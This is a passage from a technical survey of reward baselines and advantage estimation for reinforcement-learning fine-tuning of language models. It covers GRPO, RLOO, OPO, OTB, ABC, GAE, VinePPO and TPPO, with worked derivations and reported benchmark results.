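A dataset has more zero-variance groups than its average success rate suggests, because $P_0$ is lowest at a success rate of 50 per cent and rises steeply towards 0 and 100 per cent. If half the problems have a success rate of 10 per cent and the other half 90 per cent, the average is 50 per cent, but 43 per cent of groups of eight have zero variance. Bay and Yearick calculate 44 per cent for Big-Math with groups of eight. *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* (2026) reports a run in which 69 per cent of 800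 groups had zero variance. Every answer was wrong in 55 per cent of the 800 groups and right in 14.5 per cent.

These groups take as much compute to generate as any others. *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (2026) points out that they can still move the policy a little if the loss contains a KL penalty. The usual remedies are to discard them or shift sampling towards other prompts.

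Graded scores from a judge seldom tie exactly, so they leave fewer groups without a signal, but training on them can reinforce a failing answer. Suppose a judge scores four answers 1, 1, 1 and 3 out of 10, and 6 is a pass. The mean is 1.5, so the last answer has an advantage of 1.5 and training reinforces it although it fails. In *CoRPO*, Garg, Zhang and colleagues (2025) never let the baseline fall below the pass mark, which turns the four advantages into −5, −5, −5 and −3. They trained Qwen3-8B to grade solutions in mathematics or coding, and report that models trained with CoRPO did better than models trained with GRPO in the subject they had not trained on.

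The positive advantage is not an estimation error, though, because an answer that scores 3 does raise the average of a policy that usually scores 1. If a designer never wants to reinforce failures, the scores don't reflect that preference, and the raised baseline adds it manually.

### Are group-relative advantages biased?

A more technical dispute concerns groups with mixed rewards, which are the only groups that move the policy. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares the centred advantage $\hat A_i = R_i - \bar R$ with the true one, $A_i = R_i - p$. It proves that within mixed groups the average error $\hat A_i - A_i$ is negative when $p$ is below one half, positive when $p$ is above one half, and zero only when $p$ is exactly one half.

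The reason is a selection effect. A group on a hard problem counts as mixed only if it contains at least one success, so mixed groups make the policy look better at the problem than it is. For $p = 0.1$ and $G = 8$, the average success rate in mixed groups is

$$\mathbb{E}[\bar R \mid \text{mixed}] = \frac{p - p^G}{1 - p^G - (1-p)^G} = \frac{0.1}{0.57} \approx 0.176$$

On average, the baseline is too high by 0.076, so the advantages are too low by the same amount. When $p < 1/G$, the baseline is too high in every mixed group, because even one success puts the group's mean above $p$. The average error is only 0.006 at $p = 0.4$, and at $p = 0.1$ it drops to 0.004 if the group size increases to 32. Yang and colleagues conclude that training gives too little credit to correct answers on hard problems and too little blame to wrong answers on easy ones.

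Training samples all groups, not just mixed ones. Over all groups, the mean reward averages exactly $p$, so the error in the centred advantage averages zero. The revised paper acknowledges this and states that its results describe only mixed groups and do not claim that the baseline is biased over all the groups sampled in training. Garg and colleagues similarly describe the group mean as unbiased over all possible groups but too high or too low in any particular one.

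Separating correct from wrong answers shows how the two positions fit together. The table gives average advantages for $p = 0.1$ and $G = 8$:

| Response | True advantage | Group mean, mixed groups | Leave-one-out, mixed groups | Leave-one-out, all groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.9 | 0.79 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Wrong | −0.1 | −0.17 | −0.19 | −0.1 |

Subtracting the full group mean multiplies every response's advantage by 7/8, which explains the correct answer's entire drop from 0.9 to 0.79. RLOO avoids this drop, even within mixed groups. It still penalizes wrong answers too much in those groups, but this is offset by the groups where all eight answers are wrong and none is penalized. Averaged over both kinds of group, a wrong answer's advantage is −0.1, as it should be.

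In the one-logit policy, the true gradient at $p = 0.1$ is 0.09. RLOO's estimate averages 0.158 in mixed groups and is zero in the 43 per cent of groups with no reward variance, so its average over all groups is 0.09. The overestimate in mixed groups offsets the zeros from the other groups. The theorem is correct, but it does not imply that RLOO or Dr. GRPO learns too little from hard problems when the goal is to maximise the average success rate.

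#### What the reweighting does

Yang and colleagues' remedy, history-aware adaptive difficulty weighting (HA-DW), keeps a running estimate $C$ of the policy's overall success rate and multiplies each advantage by

$$\Phi_i = \lambda\, e^{\pm|\bar R - C|}$$

where $\lambda$ is a constant. The sign is positive for correct answers on problems harder than $C$ and for wrong answers on easier ones, and negative in the other two cases. With $C = 0.5$ and $\lambda = 1$, the group with one correct answer out of eight has its centred advantages changed from 0.875 and −0.125 to 1.27 and −0.09. They no longer add up to zero, and the group as a whole now pushes the probability of its own responses up.

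Since the average gradient was already right up to a constant, a weighting like this cannot be correcting it. It changes the objective, as GRPO's divisor does, and Decugis and colleagues classify it among the methods that do so, though they give no closed formula for what it maximises. The weights they list imply that in large groups it multiplies the pull of each problem by

$$(1-p)\,e^{C-p} + p\,e^{p-C}$$

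again with $\lambda = 1$. With $C = 0.5$, this is 1.41 at both $p = 0.1$ and $p = 0.9$, and 1 in the middle. In expectation, then, it favours very hard and very easy problems alike, much as dividing by the standard deviation does. Boosting the blame for rare failures on an easy problem is also a way of learning more from that problem.

The method can still be useful, judging by the reported results. Yang and colleagues added it to GRPO and two of its variants, GSPO and DAPO, on three models with 3 to 8 billion weights. The average over five mathematics benchmarks rose in all nine combinations, by 0.9 to 2.9 points, and the average over two coding benchmarks rose by 1.6 to 3.4. With GRPO on Qwen3-4B-Base, the mathematics average went from 46.5 to 48.7. On MATH500, one of the mathematics benchmarks, accuracy rose by 3.4 points on the hardest problems and hardly changed on the easier ones.

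Yang and colleagues take the gain on hard problems as indirect evidence of the bias. This evidence is weak, because deliberately reweighting prompts could produce the same gain even if there were no bias. Tracking the policy's progress accounts for only part of the improvement. With $C$ fixed at 0.4, 0.5 or 0.6 for the whole run, the 4-billion-parameter model still averaged between 47.8 and 48.1, which preserves well over half of the full improvement. Comparing HA-DW with a plain reweighting of prompts, such as MaxRL's, would help distinguish the two explanations, but the main experiments compare it only with the unmodified methods.

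## Which baseline gives the lowest variance?

The constant baseline with the lowest variance is a weighted average of the rewards, in which a response counts for more if its log-probability has a larger gradient. The policy's expected reward on the prompt, which a group mean estimates, is commonly described as the best baseline. It is often a good choice, but it does not generally give the lowest variance.

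### Deriving the best constant

As before, let $s$ stand for $\nabla \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$. For a single prompt, the variance of the estimator $(R-b)\,s$ is its average squared length minus the squared length of its mean:

$$\mathrm{Var}(b) = \mathbb{E}\big[(R-b)^2\,\|s\|^2\big] - \|\nabla J\|^2$$

A valid baseline leaves the mean unchanged, so only the first term depends on $b$. Multiplying out the square gives a quadratic:

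$$\mathbb{E}\big[R^2\|s\|^2\big] - 2b\,\mathbb{E}\big[R\,\|s\|^2\big] + b^2\,\mathbb{E}\big[\|s\|^2\big]$$

Setting its derivative to zero gives the minimum:

$$b^* = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[\|s\|^2 R\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[\|s\|^2\big]}$$

Greensmith, Bartlett and Baxter (2004), in *Variance Reduction Techniques for Gradient Estimates in Reinforcement Learning*, derived this baseline for a general class of decision problems. Greensmith and colleagues also worked out the price of using any other constant:

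$$\mathrm{Var}(b) = \mathrm{Var}(b^*) + \mathbb{E}\big[\|s\|^2\big]\,(b-b^*)^2$$

The gap between the best baseline and the expected reward $V$ is

$$b^* - V = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}\big(\|s\|^2, R\big)}{\mathbb{E}\big[\|s\|^2\big]}$$

The variance-minimizing baseline equals the expected reward exactly when a response's reward is uncorrelated with its squared gradient norm. The earlier example with rewards of 10 and 11 met this condition because both responses had gradients of the same size.

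The common rule has some theoretical support, but for a different kind of problem. In *The Optimal Reward Baseline for Gradient-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Weaver and Tao (2001) studied a learner that acts forever and collects a reward at every step. They proved that the best constant baseline approaches the average reward as the weight on distant rewards approaches the weight on immediate ones. Most of the rewards that follow an action then arrive too late to depend on it, so their sum is almost uncorrelated with the action's gradient. In a three-state test system, the best constant rose from about 0.6 times the average reward with heavy discounting to almost exactly the average with very little discounting.

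A language model that gets one score for a finished response has no such stream of unrelated rewards. Accordingly, the 2022 paper *On Reinforcement Learning and Distribution Matching for Fine-Tuning Language Models* says that the mean reward, though widely used, is not the optimal constant baseline.

### When the expected reward makes things worse

In *ABC*, Pan, Draye and Schölkopf (2026) give an example in which subtracting the exact expected reward gives a higher variance than subtracting nothing. The example uses the one-logit policy again, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. If the policy succeeds with probability 0.8, the gradient of the log-probability is 0.2 for a success and −0.8 for a failure, and the true gradient of the expected reward is 0.16.

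| Baseline | Estimate after a success | Estimate after a failure | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (none) | 0.2 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.0064 |
| 0.8 (expected reward) | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.16 | 0.0576 |
| 0.2 (optimal) | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0 |

Failures are rare here, but each one has a squared gradient 16 times as large as a success does. The best baseline therefore has to be close to the reward for failure:

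$$b^* = \frac{0.8 \times 0.04 \times 1 + 0.2 \times 0.64 \times 0}{0.8 \times 0.04 + 0.2 \times 0.64} = \frac{0.032}{0.16} = 0.2$$

For two possible outputs, Weaver and Tao recover Dayan's 1990 result that the best baseline is the sum of the two rewards, each weighted by the probability of the other output. If success has probability $p$ and earns a reward of 1, and failure earns 0, this baseline is $1-p$. Using the expected reward, $p$, as the baseline gives more variance than using no baseline when $p$ is above two thirds.

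Having no baseline works well here only because the reward for failure is 0. If the rewards were 1 for failure and 2 for success, the variance would be 0.23 with no baseline and still 0.0576 with the expected reward as the baseline.

The optimal baseline also helps language-model training less than the example suggests. With rewards of 0 and 1, $b^*$ is the share of the total squared gradient norm that comes from correct responses. Suppose half the responses are correct, and the wrong ones have twice the squared gradient norm of the correct ones. The best baseline is then 1/3, but using the expected reward of 1/2 increases the estimator's average squared length by only an eighth. The expected reward is a much worse baseline only when gradient norms vary widely and correlate with the reward.

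### Using length in place of the gradient norm

Finding $b^*$ exactly would take a lot of computation because it depends on the size of each response's gradient. The software normally adds up the losses of many responses and makes one backward pass, the calculation that produces the gradient. This gives the gradient of the sum, from which the individual sizes can't be recovered. Finding them would ordinarily take a separate backward pass for every response, and for a model with eight billion weights each gradient has eight billion entries.

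Hao, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *On-Policy RL with Optimal Reward Baseline*, use response length instead. They assume that the gradients of different tokens are roughly orthogonal, meaning that they point in unrelated directions, and that their sizes follow the same distribution. The squared gradient norm is then proportional to the number of tokens $|y|$, and the baseline becomes

$$\hat b = \frac{\sum_i |y_i|\,R_i}{\sum_i |y_i|}$$

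The method is called OPO. Suppose a group has two correct answers of 500 tokens each and two wrong answers of 1,000 and 2,000 tokens. The ordinary mean reward is 0.5, but the length-weighted mean is 1,000/4,000, or 0.25. Correct answers get an advantage of 0.75 and wrong ones −0.25. The advantages add up to zero across tokens, since 1,000 tokens get 0.75 and 3,000 get −0.25, but not across responses.

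Hao and colleagues compared OPO with GRPO on mathematics problems, training both only on fresh responses, with eight per problem. Single-attempt accuracy was nearly the same: OPO scored 95.3 per cent against GRPO's 95.1 on MATH-500, 68.5 against 68.0 on AIME 2024, and 50.0 against 50.2 on AIME 2025. OPO did better when one correct answer in 16 attempts was enough. On AIME 2025 it scored 85.3 per cent against 81.3, but this is a gap of little more than one problem, since the competition has only 30. OPO also drifted less from its starting policy. Only GRPO divided by the group's standard deviation, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the baseline.

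Evidence that length is a good proxy is mixed. In the measurements described earlier, He and colleagues found that gradient noise rose with length on one mathematics question. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Optimal Token Baseline*, found that responses of the same length could differ widely in estimated gradient size, and that a longer response could have a smaller total than a shorter one in the same group. A long response made mostly of predictable tokens might have a smaller gradient than a short one full of uncertain choices.

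### The Optimal Token Baseline

Li and colleagues replace length with a quantity calculated from the policy's token probabilities. Their four-step method, the Optimal Token Baseline (OTB), also gives each token position its own baseline.

**Estimate the size of each token's gradient.** The model's last layer produces a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and a softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. The gradient of the chosen token's log-probability with respect to the logits is a vector with $1-\pi(y_t)$ at the chosen token and $-\pi(v)$ at every other token $v$. Its squared length is

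$$\hat w_t = 1 - 2\,\pi(y_t) + \sum_v \pi(v)^2$$

where all probabilities are conditional on the prompt and the text so far. If the policy gives two candidate tokens probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, choosing the likely one gives $\hat w_t = 0.08$ and choosing the unlikely one gives 1.28. That is the same 16-to-1 ratio as in the earlier example.

This formula needs no backward pass. For the weights of the last layer, the gradient norm is the length of the logit gradient times the length of the layer's input. Many current models normalise that input to a nearly constant length, so the proxy works well there. Extending it to the rest of the network requires assuming that the other layers pass gradients back with no preferred direction.

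The cumulative weight $\hat W_t = \sum_{j \le t} \hat w_j$, which Li and colleagues call realized energy, estimates the squared gradient accumulated over a response up to position $t$.

**Average the rewards at each position.** With $N$ responses in the group, the baseline at position $t$ is

$$\hat B_t = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{N} G_t^{(i)}\,\hat W_t^{(i)}}{\sum_{i=1}^{N} \hat W_t^{(i)}}$$

where $G_t$ is the total reward from position $t$ onwards. If the only reward comes at the end, $G_t$ is the response's reward $R$ at every position. The sum leaves out responses that have already ended.

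**Subtract.** The advantage of token $t$ is $G_t - \hat B_t$. Here is the calculation for a group with one correct and one wrong response, each three tokens long:

| Token | $\hat w_t$, correct | $\hat w_t$, wrong | $\hat W_t$, correct | $\hat W_t$, wrong | Baseline | Advantage, correct | Advantage, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.25 | 0.75 | −0.25 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.33 | 0.67 | −0.33 |
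| 3 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.33 | −0.67 |

An equal-weight mean would give advantages of 0.5 and −0.5 at every token. Under OTB, the correct response's unlikely third token raises that response's cumulative weight, which moves the baseline towards its reward and shrinks its advantage.

These numbers do not show which token helped. The third token may have been the decisive step in the solution, yet it gets the smallest advantage. A baseline shared by every response at a given position only changes the noise, although Li and colleagues write that the method "assigns credit precisely". In *From Outcomes to Actions*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) study a task with several rounds of web search. A successful search made a correct final answer much more likely, and a failed one made it less likely. The gap between the expected reward after a search and the group's mean reward grew as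 they allowed more rounds. OTB does not account for these changes, because it subtracts the same number at position $t$ whether the search before it succeeded or failed.

#### How optimal is it?

The exact best baseline for each position depends on how the gradients of different tokens align, so computing it would require storing a full gradient for every token. Li and colleagues avoid this with two assumptions. First, they assume that tokens in the same response push the weights in similar directions, the opposite of OPO's assumption, which lets them use the response's total energy in place of the interactions between token gradients. Second, they assume that responses to the same prompt have about the same energy in their remaining tokens.

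Under these assumptions, their derivation gives a mixture of two baselines:

$$\alpha_t\,\hat B_t + (1-\alpha_t)\,\bar G_t$$

Here $\bar G_t$ is the ordinary group mean and $\alpha_t$ is the share of the average total energy that responses have accumulated by position $t$. A tenth of the way through a response, the ordinary mean should make up 90 per cent of the result. The method instead uses only $\hat B_t$ at every position, so the derivation does not fully support calling it "optimal", especially for early tokens.

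Li and colleagues drop it partly because a response's later energy is unknown during generation. This reason seems unnecessary, since the software computes advantages after all the responses are finished. Their proof that OTB beats a single energy-weighted baseline applies to the approximate objective, so it does not guarantee lower variance for the actual gradient.

#### Is it unbiased?

Li and colleagues prove that the exact $B_t^*$ adds no bias, because it is a fixed number for each prompt and position. The estimate $\hat B_t$ does add bias, because it includes the reward and weight of the response being evaluated. They acknowledge that this bias is of order $1/N$ and call it negligible, comparing it to the bias of GRPO's group mean.

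The comparison understates the problem. Let $w_i$ be the weight of response $i$ and $b_{-i}$ the weighted average reward of the others. The same algebra as for the ordinary mean gives

$$R_i - \hat b = \left(1 - \frac{w_i}{\sum_j w_j}\right)(R_i - b_{-i})$$

When the weights are equal, the first factor is $(N-1)/N$ for every response, so a larger learning rate can offset it. No single learning rate can do this when the weights are unequal, because the factor then shrinks the advantages of high-weight responses more than those of others.

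For the one-logit policy with exact squared gradients as weights and four responses per group, the average estimate is 75 per cent of the true gradient when the policy succeeds half the time, but only 53 per cent when it succeeds 80 or 20 per cent of the time. An equal-weight mean gives 75 per cent in all three cases. Self-inclusion with squared-gradient weights therefore gives easy and hard prompts too little influence. In groups of 32, the distortion almost disappears, because the estimate is 97 per cent of the true gradient at a success rate of half and 96 per cent at the other two rates. The distortion should also be milder in real language models if weights summed over thousands of tokens vary less between responses.

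Once three of the four responses have ended, the average includes only the longest one. Its baseline then equals its own reward, so its remaining tokens have an advantage of zero and get no feedback.

Leaving each response out of its own baseline, as RLOO does, would remove the bias. Li and colleagues' formula includes every response in the sum, and so does the formula in *Optimal Token Baseline (OTB)*, the method's documentation page in the open-source training library verl.

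#### The experiments

Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B-Base to solve mathematics problems in a single response, and Qwen2.5-7B to solve them while writing and running Python code in up to five turns. A program checked the answers. The main runs used groups of 16 and only fresh responses, with no KL penalty. The table gives each method's highest accuracy during training, in per cent, averaged over 32 attempts per problem.

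| Method | AIME 2025, single response | AIME 2024, single response | AIME 2025, with code | AIME 2024, with code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 25.3 | 31.4 | 18.5 | 27.6 |
| RLOO | 24.4 | 29.0 | 20.1 | 25.0 |
| OPO | 27.3 | 35.3 | 20.8 | 29.9 |
| One energy-weighted baseline per prompt | 30.1 | 33.1 | 21.2 | 30.6 |
| SimpleTIR | – | – | 26.7 | 37.9 |
| OTB | 30.3 | 37.3 | 28.1 | 41.5 |

SimpleTIR, a method for training with tools, discards invalid responses to keep training stable. OTB's lead was largest in the runs with code. On the easier MATH500 problems, the OTB-trained model scored 93.4 per cent with one response per problem, almost the same as OPO's 93.3.

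The training curves suggest why the scores differ. OTB's gradient norm stayed steady, while with the other methods it eventually surged and accuracy collapsed. In the runs with code, those methods collapsed within about 100 steps, except SimpleTIR, which collapsed later. OTB also remained stable with responses of up to 16,000 tokens, with ten turns, and with a 14-billion-parameter model.

Two further tests support the choice of weights. Replacing the energy estimate with length made training collapse early, even with a separate baseline at each position. Using only the current token's $\hat w_t$, without adding the earlier ones, gave lower scores on both tasks.

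The results are strong evidence that OTB makes training more stable, but weaker evidence that an optimal baseline is the reason. Part of the effect could come from the bias, which shrinks the updates from high-energy responses and removes the updates from the ends of the longest ones. Comparing OTB with a version that leaves each response out of its own baseline would help to settle this. The paper's measurements of gradient variance also rely on the same proxy that the method uses.

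OTB with groups of four performed about as well as OTB with groups of 32, and used 66 per cent fewer tokens for single responses and 68 per cent fewer with code. Each step with groups of four generates an eighth as many responses, so if responses were about equally long, the smaller groups must have needed roughly two and a half times as many steps. These savings are relative to OTB with groups of 32, so they don't show how many tokens OTB would save compared with GRPO.

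verl includes OTB and OPO alongside GRPO and RLOO. OTB needs no extra backward passes, but it requires turning off verl's fused kernels, which are optimised routines that compute token probabilities without making the logits available.

### Going beyond a baseline

A baseline is the simplest kind of control variate, a quantity with a known average that is subtracted to cancel noise. A baseline cannot depend on the token being evaluated, so it cannot remove the randomness of the model's later choices. Pan and colleagues' method, Advantage-Based Control Variates (ABC), also subtracts the predicted effect of those choices.

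It uses a critic that predicts the expected reward $\hat V_t$ before each token and the advantage $\hat A_t(v)$ of every token $v$ that could come next. For the token at position $t$, the gradient estimate is

$$\hat g_t = \Big(R - \hat V_t - \sum_{k \ge t} \hat A_k(y_k)\Big)\,\nabla \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) + \sum_v \hat A_t(v)\,\nabla \pi_\theta(v \mid x, y_{<t})$$

The bracket contains the part of the reward that the critic failed to predict. The software makes the predicted advantages average zero under the policy, so subtracting those of later tokens adds no bias. Subtracting the current token's predicted advantage would remove part of the real gradient, but the last term adds that part back, averaged over the whole vocabulary instead of taken from a single sampled token. An inaccurate critic can therefore make the estimate noisier but cannot bias it.

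In the example with a success probability of 0.8, the exact advantages are 0.2 for success and −0.8 for failure. The bracket is $1 - 0.8 - 0.2 = 0$ after a success and $0 - 0.8 + 0.8 = 0$ after a failure, so the estimate always equals the last term, $0.2 \times 0.16 + (-0.8) \times (-0.16) = 0.16$, which is the true gradient. With exact predictions and a scorer that always gives the same response the same reward, the estimate has no noise for any number of possible tokens, whereas a constant baseline usually leaves some. Pan and colleagues point out that their optimality proof covers each token's contribution separately, not the sum over a whole response.

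In tests on mathematics with policies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights, subtracting the critic's predicted value reduced the variance on the first update by about 30 per cent compared with no baseline, so the predicted value helped here despite the counterexample. ABC reduced the variance further for the smallest and largest policies but not for the middle one, probably because the critic made extreme errors on a few responses.

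Average accuracy on MATH500, in per cent, was as follows:

| Policy size | No baseline | Dr. GRPO | ABC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 29.5 | 47.4 | 53.2 |
| 1.7 billion | 62.3 | 67.1 | 68.8 |
| 4 billion | 75.5 | 80.3 | 78.5 |

ABC updated the policy 100 times and Dr. GRPO about 6,000 times. Each ABC update used 8,192 responses, so ABC generated about 0.8 million responses during training, compared with about 1.6 million for Dr. GRPO. ABC also used a learning rate ten times as high, while larger rates often made Dr. GRPO collapse. With the 4-billion-weight policy, ABC solved fewer problems at least once in 32 attempts than Dr. GRPO did on all four benchmarks.

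Pan and colleagues also tried using the critic's predicted advantages directly, without the correction that removes bias. This version learned faster at first but slowed down while ABC kept improving.

The critic requires the most compute. It had eight billion weights even when the policy had only 0.6 billion. Before the runs began, Pan and colleagues trained it on about 8.2 million stored responses, roughly ten times as many as ABC generated during training. They did not compare ABC's total compute with Dr. GRPO's.

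## When is a learned critic worth its cost?

A learned critic is most useful when responses take a lot of computation to produce and each update uses only a few of them. With large batches, a group average usually works about as well and needs less computation. The critic is typically a network as large as the policy, and Choi and colleagues estimate that training one roughly doubles the memory and computation that optimization requires. But with a critic, a run needs only one response per prompt, and each token can have its own advantage.

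### Credit within a response

Let $\hat V_t$ be the critic's prediction of the expected reward just before token $t$. If the prediction rises once the token is in place, the token seems to have helped. The temporal-difference error measures this change:

$$\delta_t = r_t + \hat V_{t+1} - \hat V_t$$

Here $r_t$ is zero for every token except the last, which receives the response's reward $R$. No reward follows the last token, so $\hat V_{t+1}$ is zero there.

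Suppose a three-token response turns out to be correct and earns a reward of 1, and the critic's predictions before the three tokens are 0.5, 0.9 and 0.6. The temporal-difference errors are 0.4, −0.3 and 0.4. The second token may have been a mistake that the third token repaired, or the critic may have misjudged it. One response cannot settle which. Generalised advantage estimation (GAE), which Schulman and colleagues analysed in their 2015 paper, has a setting $\lambda$ between 0 and 1 that controls how much the advantages rely on the critic:

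$$\hat A_t = \delta_t + \lambda\,\delta_{t+1} + \lambda^2\,\delta_{t+2} + \dots$$

| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction before the token | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Temporal-difference error | 0.4 | −0.3 | 0.4 |
| Advantage, $\lambda = 0$ | 0.4 | −0.3 | 0.4 |
| Advantage, $\lambda = 0.5$ | 0.35 | −0.1 | 0.4 |
| Advantage, $\lambda = 1$ | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 |

At $\lambda = 1$ the intermediate predictions cancel and the advantage is $R - \hat V_t$, so the critic serves only as a baseline that changes from token to token. At $\lambda = 0$ the advantage is the change in the critic's prediction from one token to the next, and the reward appears only in the last token's advantage. Using the critic's later predictions in place of the outcome is called bootstrapping. The full formula also has a discount factor that reduces the influence of later rewards, but language-model training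 usually sets it to 1.

#### Trading variance for bias

Take the earlier example of a substitution that raises the policy's chance of solving a problem from 0.5 to 0.9, so that its true advantage is 0.4. To keep the arithmetic short, suppose that one more token finishes the response. If the critic correctly predicts 0.5 before the substitution and $\hat V_2$ after it, the estimated advantage is

$$\hat A_1 = (\hat V_2 - 0.5) + \lambda\,(R - \hat V_2)$$

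The reward is 1 nine times out of ten, so its variance is 0.09. The table compares a critic whose estimate reflects the improvement, $\hat V_2 = 0.9$, with one whose estimate does not, $\hat V_2 = 0.5$.

| $\lambda$ | Average estimate, accurate critic | Average estimate, critic that misses it | Variance with either critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.0225 |
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.09 |

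Bootstrapping removes the noise from the rest of the response, but it biases the advantage when the critic's prediction after the token is wrong. An error in the prediction before the token does not bias the policy gradient, because that prediction acts as an ordinary baseline.

In long responses, even a $\lambda$ close to 1 can mean heavy bootstrapping. The actual reward has a weight of $\lambda^{T-1}$ in the first token's advantage, where $T$ is the number of tokens. With $\lambda = 0.95$ and 1,000 tokens, that weight is below $10^{-22}$, so the first token's advantage depends almost entirely on the critic.

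### Why critics fell out of favour

Two papers from 2024 helped to popularise training without a critic. *Back to Basics*, by Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues, returned to REINFORCE for learning from human feedback, with the RLOO baseline. The DeepSeekMath paper introduced GRPO for mathematics. Both methods give every token in a response the same advantage. According to *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2026), open-source developers largely abandoned critics after DeepSeek used GRPO to train DeepSeek-R1, a strong reasoning model. They did so because critics take up memory, complicate training and make unreliable predictions.

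The success of methods without a critic, such as GRPO and RLOO, was surprising because reinforcement-learning theory treats assigning credit to individual steps as important, especially when the reward comes late. In *VinePPO*, Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024) suggested that these methods could match PPO because PPO's critic estimated values inaccurately. On mathematics problems, the critics they tested often misjudged how likely a partial solution was to succeed, and were barely better than chance at comparing alternative next steps.

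VinePPO replaces the critic with sampling. The software feeds a partial response back to the policy, has it write $K$ different continuations, and averages their rewards:

$$\hat V(x, y_{<t}) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} R_k$$

The advantage of a reasoning step is the value after the step minus the value before it, and every token in the step gets the same advantage. The resulting gradient is unbiased for any $K$, but it can be noisy. If the policy succeeds half the time and $K$ is 8, a step that doesn't change the chance of success still gets an advantage with a standard deviation of 0.25.

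Kazemnejad and colleagues trained two models, with 1.1 and 7 billion weights, on school and competition mathematics. They first tuned PPO extensively, then changed only how it computed advantages to create VinePPO. VinePPO reached higher accuracy than PPO, GRPO and RLOO. Although its steps generally took longer, it matched the other methods' best results in as little as a third of the time. This is good evidence that accurate credit assignment helps and that the critics had not been providing it.

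The approach requires more generation and scoring as responses get longer. A response with 50 steps and eight continuations per step needs about 400 extra generations, each of which must be scored. That may be acceptable when a program checks the answer, but a live judge would have to read all 400.

### Repairing the critic

Several later methods keep the critic and try to make it more reliable. The simplest is to train the critic before the policy starts to change. A new critic is usually a copy of the language model with its output layer replaced by one that produces a single number, so its first predictions carry little information. Pretraining the critic on the starting policy's responses keeps those predictions out of the first policy updates.

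Another repair changes the critic's training target, $\hat V_t + \hat A_t$, whose advantage term is computed with a separate $\lambda$, called $\lambda_V$. If $\lambda_V$ is below 1, the target includes the critic's own later predictions, so its errors can feed back into its training. Decoupled GAE avoids this by setting $\lambda_V = 1$, which trains the critic on the actual reward, while the policy's advantages can still use a smaller $\lambda$.

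VAPO, which Yue and colleagues introduced in 2025, adjusts the policy's $\lambda$ to the length $H$ of each response:

$$\lambda = 1 - \frac{1}{\alpha H}$$

With $\alpha = 0.5$, $\lambda$ is 0.998 for a response of 1,000 tokens and 0.9998 for one of 10,000. In both cases, the actual reward has a weight of about $e^{-1/\alpha}$, or 0.14, in the first token's advantage. A larger $\alpha$ increases this weight and so reduces bootstrapping. The weight is almost zero at $\alpha = 0.1$ and 0.51 at $\alpha = 1.5$.

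A privileged critic receives information that the policy does not have, such as a reference solution. Using it as a baseline adds no bias, provided that the extra information does not depend on the token being evaluated. Wei and colleagues compared critics with and without the reference answer and solution in mathematics training. At the last token of a response, the privileged critic explained 97 per cent of the variance in the reward and the ordinary one 53 per cent, but the trained policies differed by at most 0.9 points on held-out problems at any batch size. The two critics predicted almost equally well near the start of a response, and the gap grew as the response went on. The extra accuracy may therefore have helped little with the earlier tokens.

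#### Tracking changes in value

A critic can predict success accurately on average and still assign credit poorly to individual steps, because credit depends on how its prediction changes between steps. In *TPPO*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) sampled 128 continuations at each of nine points in each response to estimate the chance of success, then checked whether a PPO critic had correctly predicted a rise or a fall between neighbouring points. The critic was right 50.3 per cent of the time early in training and 45.9 per cent at the end. When the policy wrongly concluded in one response that an equation had only one solution, its chance of success fell by 0.99, but the critic's prediction rose by 0.04.

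Some disagreement is unavoidable, because most steps hardly change the chance of success and 128 continuations are too few to reliably show the direction of a tiny change. But this noise does not explain the result, since filtering out the noisiest comparisons in a separate test raised a standard critic's accuracy only from 50.5 to 51.2 per cent.

Tracking-Value PPO (TPPO) builds the critic around changes. When the reward is 1 or 0, the value $V_t$ is the probability of success, and each new token is a piece of evidence about it. By Bayes' rule, the evidence adds up once probabilities are written as log-odds, $\log\frac{V}{1-V}$:

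$$\log\frac{V_{t+1}}{1-V_{t+1}} - \log\frac{V_t}{1-V_t} = \log\frac{P(y_t \mid \text{success})}{P(y_t \mid \text{failure})}$$

Both probabilities on the right are also conditional on the prompt and the text so far. The ratio is 9 for the substitution that raises the chance of success from 0.5 to 0.9, so the policy picks this token nine times as often in responses that succeed as in those that fail. A standard critic predicts each value separately, whereas TPPO's critic outputs a number at every position, adds up the numbers so far, and converts the sum into a probability. It learns from the final outcomes, as a standard critic does, and needs no extra responses.

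Wang and colleagues trained two base models on about 30,000 mathematics problems, with eight responses per prompt. The table shows average accuracy on seven mathematics benchmarks, in per cent:

| Method | Qwen3-4B-Base | Qwen3-8B-Base |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 34.6 | 37.5 |
| GRPO | 35.4 | 38.5 |
| VAPO | 32.0 | 37.6 |
| TPPO | 41.6 | 45.9 |

With one response per prompt, the 8-billion-parameter model scored 44.9 with TPPO and 37.4 with PPO. With a 9-billion-parameter model, TPPO also beat PPO by an average of 7 points on five coding benchmarks.

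These gains are large, but the reason for them is less certain. When the policy stayed fixed and both critics used the same loss, the new design raised the critic's accuracy in predicting the direction of changes only from 50.7 to 52.7 per cent. The gap widened to between 4 and 7 points during full training. The benefit seems to require both the new design and TPPO's cross-entropy loss, which penalises confident mistakes heavily. When Wang and colleagues replaced that loss with the squared error of standard PPO, accuracy fell early and stayed well below that of the other versions. A standard critic with cross-entropy did better than PPO but not as well as TPPO.

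### Where PPO and GRPO cross over

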